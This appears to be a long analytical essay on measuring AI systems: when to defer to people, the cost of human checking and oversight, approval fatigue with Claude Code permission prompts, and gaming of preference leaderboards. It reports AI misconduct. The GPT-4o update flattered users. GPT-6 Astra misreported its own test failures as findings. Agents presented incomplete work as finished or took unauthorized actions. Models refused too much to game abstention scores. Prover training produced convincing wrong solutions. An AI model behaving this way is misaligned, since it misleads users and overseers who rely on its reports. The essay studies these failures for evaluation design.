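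A person's time also costs something. If a mistake costs *L* and the person's time on the case costs *m*, the system should defer only when

$$L\,\bigl(h(x)-a(x)\bigr)>m$$

The treasurer is 14 percentage points more likely than the system to be right about J. Smith. Deferring takes ten minutes of someone paid £30 an hour, which costs £5. If a mistake costs £200, deferring is worth £28, well above that cost. If a mistake costs £20, deferring is worth only £2.80, so the system should not defer.

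When more cases deserve a person's attention than the person has time for, the system should pass on those with the largest gain per minute. If the person has half an hour, reviewing five cases that each take five minutes and gain 10 percentage points is better than reviewing one case that takes the whole half hour and gains 30 points. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the person's limited time, so it may send forty cases on a day when there is time for five.

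To test deferral, a tester needs the person's decision on every case in a random sample, including the cases the system would have kept. Without those decisions, the tester can't tell whether the system kept cases it should have deferred. Suppose the system alone gets 80 of 100 cases right and the person alone gets 75. The system defers 20 cases, of which it would have got 8 right and the person gets 14 right. Together they get 72 + 14 = 86. Deferring 20 cases at random would give about 79 on average, so the system's choice of cases adds about seven correct decisions. The comparison with random deferral is needed because a system paired with an excellent person would score well whichever cases it deferred.

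The hard part is estimating *h*(*x*), because it differs from person to person and a general-purpose model usually has no record of how its user has done on similar cases. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to report confidence so that users can decide whether to act, verify or defer. Users then have to judge their own ability, which is reasonable where they know their limits. This approach doesn't help when an agent has to decide by itself whether to interrupt someone.

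### Tests of agents that ask

Agent benchmarks often rule out asking. AA-Briefcase, another of Artificial Analysis' tests, has 91 tasks from simulated business projects lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis tells the agent that it can't interact with the user and should note any assumptions in its final summary, so an agent that notices an ambiguity in the brief has no way to resolve it. The agent can abandon a task only if the task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. The firm's version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule. That rewards restraint, but the agent still gets no credit for checking with someone first.

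*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced detailed bug reports with vague summaries and let agents question a stand-in user who had the full report. Agents that asked questions got useful information and fixed more bugs. But the models were poor at telling a vague report from a complete one, so they often misjudged when to ask.

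Knowing what to ask is a separate skill. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with exactly one missing fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some failed to find the right question even for problems they could solve when given the fact.

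*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that have no good answer, including ones that rest on a false premise or omit essential information. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. This fits the argument about grading, since such training typically rewards only a correct final answer. All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's improvement on AA-Omniscience suggests that newer models could do considerably better.

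A tester should write each task in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed, and give the missing fact to a stand-in user whom the agent can ask. The tester can then measure how often the agent asks when it needs to and how often it asks unnecessarily.

The share of incomplete tasks in a benchmark strongly affects how useful an agent's questions look. Suppose an agent asks a question on 90% of the incomplete tasks and 60% of the complete ones. If half of the benchmark's tasks are incomplete, 60% of its questions are necessary. If only one real task in ten is incomplete, the agent asks 63 questions per 100 tasks, and only nine are necessary. An agent with rates of 70% and 5% would ask about 12 questions, of which seven are necessary. Most people would prefer the second agent, although it misses more of the incomplete tasks. Testers should therefore weight the results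 by how common incomplete tasks are in real use and deduct points for every question.

Some benchmarks include tasks that the agent should decline, and an agent can pass these by doing nothing, without recognising that it should decline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The benchmark checks the final state of the airline's database, which should be unchanged when the rules forbid a request. To earn credit for declining, an agent should have to name the obstacle or pass the case to the right person.

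### How abstention scores go wrong

The easiest way to avoid mistakes is to refuse too much. Under the threshold rule, a model that never answers scores zero, which can still rank high. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Because each error lost one point, a model that always said "I don't know" would have ranked fourth.

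A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by declining too many others. Publishing coverage, the share of questions it answers, next to the score exposes this. The tester can also ask for the model's best guess on the questions it declined. If the model was meant to answer whenever it had at least a 90% chance of being right, and 97% of those guesses are right, it declined questions it should have answered. Developers also have an incentive to make models answer too often, because users may drop a product that keeps saying it doesn't know.

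A system can also hand over only the cases that nobody wants. Suppose an office handles 95 simple claims that take two minutes each and five disputes that take an hour each. A system that does all the simple claims and defers the disputes has 95% coverage, but it saves only 190 of the 490 minutes, or 39%. The staff are left with only disputes, which may still be the right division of labour if they handle disputes better than the system does. The tester should measure coverage in minutes of human work as well as in cases, and ask the people who receive the cases whether the handover included what they needed to decide.

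The results must also include deferred cases. If a developer counts only the cases its system answered, the system looks more reliable each time it defers a difficult case, even if nobody resolves it.

Finally, people may decide the deferred cases badly. These cases are often hard for everyone, so a person's average accuracy on all cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on the deferred ones. In the example with 100 cases, the person got 14 of the 20 deferred cases right. If the cases arrive in a rush at the end of the day and she gets only seven right, the pair scores 79, one fewer than the system would have scored alone.

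How a system presents a case to a person can change that person's decision. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, had people classify wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred. People did better when they were told that the system had deferred but not shown its prediction. Seeing the uncertain prediction may have misled them.

A tester who combines the system's deferrals with old records of what people decided would miss such effects, because those people decided without any message from the system. The records are good enough for comparing deferral rules with little effort, but before release the tester should send real deferred cases to the people who will handle them, in the same form and at the same pace as in actual use, and score the final decisions.

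## Measuring what it costs a person to check and supervise the work

A treasurer who receives finished accounts from an AI system still has to decide whether to sign them. Checking them against the bank statements takes time, but signing them unread risks approving errors. *Verification cost* is the human time and skill needed to establish whether an output is good enough to use. Accuracy scores don't include it, so a buyer who compares two systems by accuracy can easily pick the one that costs more once checking is counted.

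### The cost of a usable output

Running the system costs *r* and checking its output costs *v*. If the person rejects the output, someone has to repair it, which costs *R*. If the person accepts an output with a serious error in it, the error does damage *D*. With *p* for the chance that the output is good, *d* for the share of bad outputs the person catches and *f* for the share of good outputs they reject by mistake, the average cost per task is

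$$C_{\text{AI}}=r+v+\bigl[(1-p)\,d+p f\bigr]R+(1-p)(1-d)\,D$$

People make mistakes too. If doing the task by hand takes *H* worth of someone's time and leaves a serious error in a share *e* of cases, it costs

$$C_{\text{hand}}=H+eD$$

Using the AI makes sense when the first cost is lower than the second. Ignoring false rejections, that happens when

$$1-p<\frac{H+eD-r-v}{dR+(1-d)D}$$

The numerator is what the person saves when the output is good, and the denominator is the average loss from a bad output. If running the system and checking its output cost more than doing the task by hand, the numerator is negative and no level of accuracy makes the system worth using.

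The cost of running the model is often small, but not always. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per benchmark task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model can run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. At best, that cuts the average task from 45 minutes to 18 and adds $26.54 to its cost. The extra speed is worth the money only if someone would otherwise sit and wait, and their time is worth at least $59 an hour.

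### When the more accurate system costs more

Suppose the treasurer's time is worth £30 an hour. She takes an hour to prepare a set of accounts by hand, and 2% of her sets contain an error that costs the club £500. System A gets 80% of sets right and links every figure to the transactions behind it, so she can check a set in 10 minutes. System B gets 90% right but gives only the final figures, so checking a set takes her 40 minutes. With either system, she catches 95% of the faulty sets and takes 40 minutes to repair each one.

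| Cost per set | By hand | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running the system | – | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Doing or checking the work | £30.00 | £5.00 | £20.00 |
| Repairs | – | £3.80 | £1.90 |
| Damage from missed errors | £10.00 | £5.00 | £2.50 |
| Total | £40.00 | £15.80 | £26.40 |

System B makes half as many errors but costs £10.60 more. Even if it made no errors, it would cost £22 as long as she kept checking it in full.

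She could stop checking. At 90% accuracy that would be a bad idea, because the average cost would rise to £52. In general, checking is worth the time when

$$(1-p)\,d\,(D-R)>v$$

This holds for System B until its accuracy reaches about 96%. If she doesn't check its work, System B becomes cheaper than System A only when its accuracy is above 97%. To be confident that it was, she would first need to check more than 100 sets in full without finding an error.

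The ranking also depends on how much a missed error costs. If it cost £50 instead of £500, her best choice would be System B with no checking, at £7 a set. A tester should therefore publish each part of the cost as well as the total, so that buyers whose errors would cost more or less can recalculate the total.

### Attention while the system works

*Oversight per task* is the human attention a task takes while the system works, in minutes or interventions. It adds another term to the cost, and it is worth keeping apart from checking because a developer can shift effort from one to the other. If an agent asks the treasurer what J. Smith's £300 was for, her answer takes half a minute, or 25p. An agent that guesses needs no oversight, but she may spend ten minutes finding the mistake later. (Pushed to its limit, a low oversight score also favours agents that nobody supervises.)

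The best-known data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% with experience, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems, though they may also have been giving the agent harder work.

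gu-log also reports that interventions inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Together these look like a real improvement, but a falling count alone can also mean that people have stopped checking or that the product no longer requires their approval. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automatic classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user approving each one. Approvals per task would drop steeply after that change even if the model were identical, so intervention counts are comparable only under the same settings.

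### How to measure it

The tester starts by recruiting people who would check this kind of work in their jobs. A student may spend an hour on faulty accounts that a bookkeeper can reject in two minutes, or may approve them because they look professional.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review that others could copy. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted each change or asked for corrections, gave the main reason, recorded how long the review took, and estimated how long they would need to write the change from scratch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they had little reason to rush. I would add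 a timer and have reviewers repair some of the rejected work, since people are bad at estimating how long things take.

METR also included 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but they were working without the projects' usual automatic checks, and standards vary from one maintainer to another. Without this comparison, METR would have blamed the AI for every rejection, including those that good human work would also have received.

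Next the tester plants errors to measure what share the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%. If they also find 30 genuine errors in 200 outputs, the outputs probably contained about 30 / 0.75 = 40, so reviewers missed about ten. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, so it is safest to copy the system's own past mistakes into outputs that are otherwise correct. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who finds something wrong in every third document will read the next one more closely. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anybody uses the work.

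A tester can randomly assign reviewers 5, 10 or 20 minutes per output. If the treasurer would catch 80%, 95% and 99% of System A's errors in those times, the cost per set would be £27.70, £15.80 and £16.96. Ten minutes would cost the least, but a tester who recorded only how long the treasurer chose to take wouldn't know that.

To measure oversight during the work, the tester needs to define an intervention. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a sequence of consecutive interactions bounded by human input. Software can count turns from a log, but approving an action takes a second and rescuing a failed job can take an afternoon. The tester should therefore count approvals, answers, corrections and takeovers separately and record the minutes for each. Counts per task are more reliable than counts per session, because the number of tasks in a session varies.

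Finally, the tester compares review time with the length of the output. If reviewers need 10 minutes for a two-page report and 16 minutes for an eight-page one that does the same job, the longer report takes less time per page but more time overall, so scoring systems by minutes per page would reward padding. Plotting minutes against length can still show whether a system's work takes long to check because it writes too much or because each page is hard to follow.

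### When people approve without reading

Review time is not enough as a measure, because the best score would go to a system whose users clicked "approve" immediately. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

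If the treasurer checked System A's accounts in one minute and caught the same small share of errors, her checking time would fall by 90%, but the cost per set would rise from £15.80 to about £89.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943, assuming they behaved the same way alongside the classifier.

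Anthropic published this test to justify a new default in its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The catch rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through.

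Still, the basic finding is believable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, and Gomes and McPeak describe the same thing at Cursor, a competitor, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts. Plans may be wrong more often. People may also read more carefully when they face one important decision instead of a hundred mostly unimportant ones, which would be a reason to design products around fewer, larger checks.

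### What reviewers make of AI work

METR's maintainer study used the automatic tests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed these tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness with human work. The adjustment divides the raw merge rate by the 68% baseline, so 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the AI changes scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. When METR converted both sets of scores into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

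Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can tidy up working code fairly quickly, so a tester should record repair time separately for each kind of rejection instead of using one average. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after review. METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't do better, and the newest model it tested dates from 2025, so the gap could be much smaller now.

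Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen when tests are written to validate one particular change. METR checked 27 bugs for this problem and found it in only one. The maintainers logged their review times, but METR published results only for their decisions, so the study shows how often the work was acceptable but not how long it took to review.

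Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgment into an automatic test. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before merging a change. Programs check whether the change works and whether it stays within limits on the files and lines it may touch. They also run the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where those tests should fail. A model judges qualities such as readability. To find gaps in the criteria, whoever wrote the task tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution.

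In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning with the new function and the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same on screen, but if anyone later changes where the function prints, only the first line will print in the new place. A maintainer would notice this problem, even though the code would pass an ordinary test.

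Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and more of these requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all can still lose points for style. The share of Fable's changes that would pass is therefore at least 49.1% and probably higher, so the score is not the percentage that maintainers would merge.

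FrontierCode is much closer to what a maintainer cares about than a plain test suite, but it still measures how well models complete tasks unattended, with stricter marking. Cognition says it wants to know how well models would serve as "real independent contributors", and nobody times a person reviewing the changes. The limits on scope should shorten review, though only a timed study could show by how much. The tasks are also private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gave the verdict "Not enough info".

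Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had one attempt, no human help, and roughly the context a new employee would get. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to evaluate and fix each mistake. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees.

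An output that scores 65% might need ten minutes of corrections, or it might have to be redone from scratch. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who read only the write-up could easily believe it, and would have to look into the failed runs to discover the mistake. Anyone could see the problem with a cluttered graphic by Fable 5.1. Both outputs lost marks, but the first would make far more work for a research group. Epoch could measure that work by timing its staff as they bring outputs up to standard, and comparing that with how long they take to do the same tasks from scratch. Some tasks already need little correction. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually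 produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Surveys are a weaker source because they rely on people's estimates of their own time, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026, TechRadar) reports that AI helps people deliver work faster but leaves them to deal with the problems it leaves behind. A sponsor that sells training or monitoring software also benefits from a high figure. Hours of checking are a net loss only if they exceed the hours saved, so a survey should ask about both, preferably for the last piece of AI work the person used rather than for a typical week.

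### Output that is easier to check

Formal proof comes closest to needing no human checking. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a small program can verify every step. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician doesn't need to read the argument, however long it is. She does need to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, because Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. For instance, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero by default, so one can prove that 2 − 5 = 0. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes the result worthless even though the proof is valid. The effort of checking therefore depends on the length and subtlety of the statement, and someone could measure it by planting errors in the statement.

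Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have tried training models to write things that are easier to judge. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called prover–verifier training. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Some rounds of training reward the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and others reward it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correctness. The prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, so its work, like System A's, was easier to check but less accurate.

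People also became worse at judging the solutions written to deceive. A model that learns to convince a verifier may also learn to convince people of false claims. A developer using this kind of training needs to measure how often people catch errors as well as how quickly they reach a verdict.

The "white-box agents" that Unger and Narayanan propose would let a person check the steps as well as the result, but training data for them is scarce. For example, a thousand finished Renaissance paintings don't show the sketches and corrections that went into them, so a model trained only on those paintings can't explain how to make one. Companies such as Mercor are already collecting records of how people do their jobs, and Meta is studying its own employees. These companies mostly want to train agents that do the work alone, but Unger and Narayanan think the same records could produce agents whose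 steps a person can follow.

They also want faster agents. They write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to him rather than having a conversation. O'Shei cites a delay of more than four minutes before Fable 5.2 begins to answer, which is long enough for most people to turn to something else. A person who has turned away is unlikely to catch a wrong assumption before the agent builds on it.

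A tester can find out whether visible steps make work easier to check by giving the same outputs to two random groups of qualified reviewers, showing only one group the agent's intermediate steps, and comparing how many minutes each group takes and what share of planted errors it catches. The steps could easily make checking worse, since they add reading and may not show how the agent arrived at its answer. Some of the planted errors should therefore be in the steps, such as a link from a figure in the accounts to the wrong transaction. System A's links make its work easy to check, but only if the treasurer opens them.

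## Ranking models by what people prefer, and how developers game it

Timing skilled reviewers is slow and expensive. The only measure involving people that AI labs have widely adopted is the *preference leaderboard*, a public ranking of models built from people's choices between pairs of answers. It takes much less effort from participants. The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as a precedent for the team tests they propose, because it gets large numbers of people to judge new models quickly. It is also the best-documented case of developers gaming this kind of test.

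### From votes to scores

A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It finds the scores *R* that best explain all the votes, on the assumption that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

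$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, lists the scores for 16–22 November. On the main text board, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. For a gap of 24 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.06</sup>), or 53.4%, so Google's model should win about 53 of 100 votes against Anthropic's, counting a tie as half a win. Even the model in 30th place, 45 points behind the leader, should win 44 of 100 votes against it.

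Claude Opus 4.6 had the same 1503 points as Fable 5.2, which came out nine months later and led Arena's boards for web development and agents. Perhaps most chat prompts are too easy to separate strong models, so people vote mainly for the prose they prefer. On the web development board, where voters can see whether a page works, the leader is expected to beat the 30th-place model 74% of the time.

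### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that LMArena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had ten. Singh and colleagues identified the versions by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

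Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 copies of one model. Their measured scores differ by luck, with some standard error. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one copy scores less than *z* standard errors above its true value, the chance that all 27 do is Φ(*z*)<sup>27</sup>. Setting this to one half gives the typical score of the luckiest copy:

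$$\Phi(z)^{27}=0.5\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi(z)=0.5^{1/27}\approx 0.975\;\Rightarrow\; z\approx 1.95$$

The average is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard errors. If a version gets *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, and ties are ignored, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points. The expected bonus therefore depends on how many versions the developer tests and how many votes each one gets.

| Equal versions tested | Bonus in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each | Points, 10,000 votes each |
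|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Ten points separated fourth place from tenth on the November text leaderboard, so a bonus of this size matters for marketing, though it makes little difference to users.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the bonus at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger numbers, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Voting noise is much smaller than that, so the simulated versions must really differ in quality. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread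 arbitrarily.

There is little real data on this. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

When versions do differ, choosing the best one is also a sensible way to find a better model. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 5 points and the standard error is also 5. The winner will then look about 14 points better than the average version, and half of that will be real. New votes after the release would remove the half due to luck. The Decoder reports that LMArena considers it good if testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. That holds if the answers that win votes on the site also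 help people elsewhere.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's entry, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place in April 2025, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users then noticed the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the votes. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model for human preference.

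A company that picked Llama 4 because of its rank would have received a different model from the one people had voted for. The experimental version's score may well have accurately reflected how much voters liked it, so the mismatch wasn't due to luck and more votes wouldn't have fixed it.

Developers can also learn what voters like from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 30%. To test how much such data help, they trained a small model on different mixtures. Without Arena data, it won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model on 500 prompts from the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena points out that an AI judge decided these contests, so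 the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. Still, it suggests that a developer can improve a lot on Arena-style prompts without making its model more knowledgeable.

### What changed, and what didn't

LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024, but it promised some changes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026.

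| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | The developer alone receives the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to capacity |
| Disclose which models leave the site | Arena keeps a public list |
| Show models to voters on fair terms | Mostly equal odds, with more exposure for new and leading models |

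Since September 2025, a score that includes votes from before a model's release has carried a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. But the bonus disappears completely only if the score leaves out the votes the developer used to choose the version. If Arena averaged 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bonus would remain. Arena has restarted a count at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

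Another rule deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a ranking before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena has become a large business, reporting more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million total votes and revenue running at $100 million a year. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes its influence on product launches and funding decisions. Arena has a reason to please the developers it ranks because they fund it, but that isn't evidence that it has changed a ranking in their favor.

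Since July 2026, Arena has shown provisional scores from models trained to predict its users' preferences, as well as scores from human votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. The provisional scores are available immediately, but the models have the same weaknesses as any substitute for real users.

### What people vote for besides usefulness

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced *style control*, which estimates how much these features affect votes and subtracts the effect. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

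$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma\,(s_A-s_B)$$

Here *P* is the chance that A wins, the *β*s are the models' strengths, the *s*s measure the style of the two answers, and *γ* is the effect of style on votes. The first version covered answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which makes the left-hand side 0.405. If A's longer answers account for 0.3 of that, the remaining 0.105 means A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

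Style control also removes some deserved credit, since an answer may be longer because it contains more of what the person needed. It corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, and counting headers and bold text doesn't show whether an answer is false or flattering.

In July 2026 Arena used AI agents to check about 1.3 million factual claims from 130,000 contests by searching the web. The agents judged 87% of the claims to be true. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal". A long answer full of facts can win the vote by looking thorough, while adding errors that nobody checks. When Arena counted accuracy as well as votes, most of the top models lost points. Its combined ranking, which users had to switch on at launch, gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

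The treasurer would face the same problem if she were voting on models. If one model returned finished accounts and another asked what J. Smith's £300 was for, she might well vote for the finished accounts and discover the mistake in them months later.

### Training a model on approval

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025 showed how a flattering model can pass a test based on people's preferences. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had also made other changes, including to how the model used memory. OpenAI's early assessment was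 that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

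The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If a model learns to get approval without being more helpful, its score will still rise on a test that counts approval. In a passage reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". People can also misjudge how much an answer helped them, as the developers in METR's study did when they believed that AI had sped them up.

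### Watching what users do

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents on people's real work, such as programming and financial analysis. It randomly assigns a model to each session and records, among other things, whether users mark the task as successful, whether they praise or complain, and whether the agent fixes its mistakes when they correct it. Because all the users work with AI, the ranking can't measure uplift.

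Scores based on behaviour can also mislead. Arena's score for responding to corrections originally counted only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would have scored 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. In September, Arena changed the score so that getting things right the first time counts.

Users also can't object to failures they don't see. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October, records how often agents take unauthorized actions, present incomplete work as finished, or attribute decisions to users who never made them. In an example from Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a user asks for slides covering everything in some notes, and the agent includes only seven of the eight points. A user who doesn't count them will probably approve. In November Arena stopped relying on users' objections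 and had AI judges from several labs review each sampled session in full. Measured failure rates generally rose, partly because Arena also revised its criteria, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

### Rules for a test that people can't easily game

These cases suggest some rules for any measure with people in it, including tests of uplift and of checking time.

Developers should register each entry before anyone sees it, specifying the version, its settings, any hidden instructions, and the number of votes or tasks after which the result will count. After the release, the tester should buy access like any other customer and rerun some of the same prompts. In the Llama 4 case, comparing answer lengths would probably have been enough to raise suspicion.

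The organizer should publish the result of every registered version, under a code name if the developer wants to keep an unreleased model secret. Readers can then see whether a score is the best of two or the best of 27. No organizer can stop developers from comparing versions privately with their own paid raters, but luck in those ratings wouldn't carry over to the public score, because different people would cast the public votes.

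At least one outcome should come from a later check instead of the user's first impression. The tester could ask a random sample of treasurers to choose between two sets of accounts, then ask an accountant to find the errors in both. The share of choices that the accountant would reverse is worth publishing next to the ranking. Developers shouldn't train on this outcome, or the check will miss the same failures that OpenAI's user trial missed.

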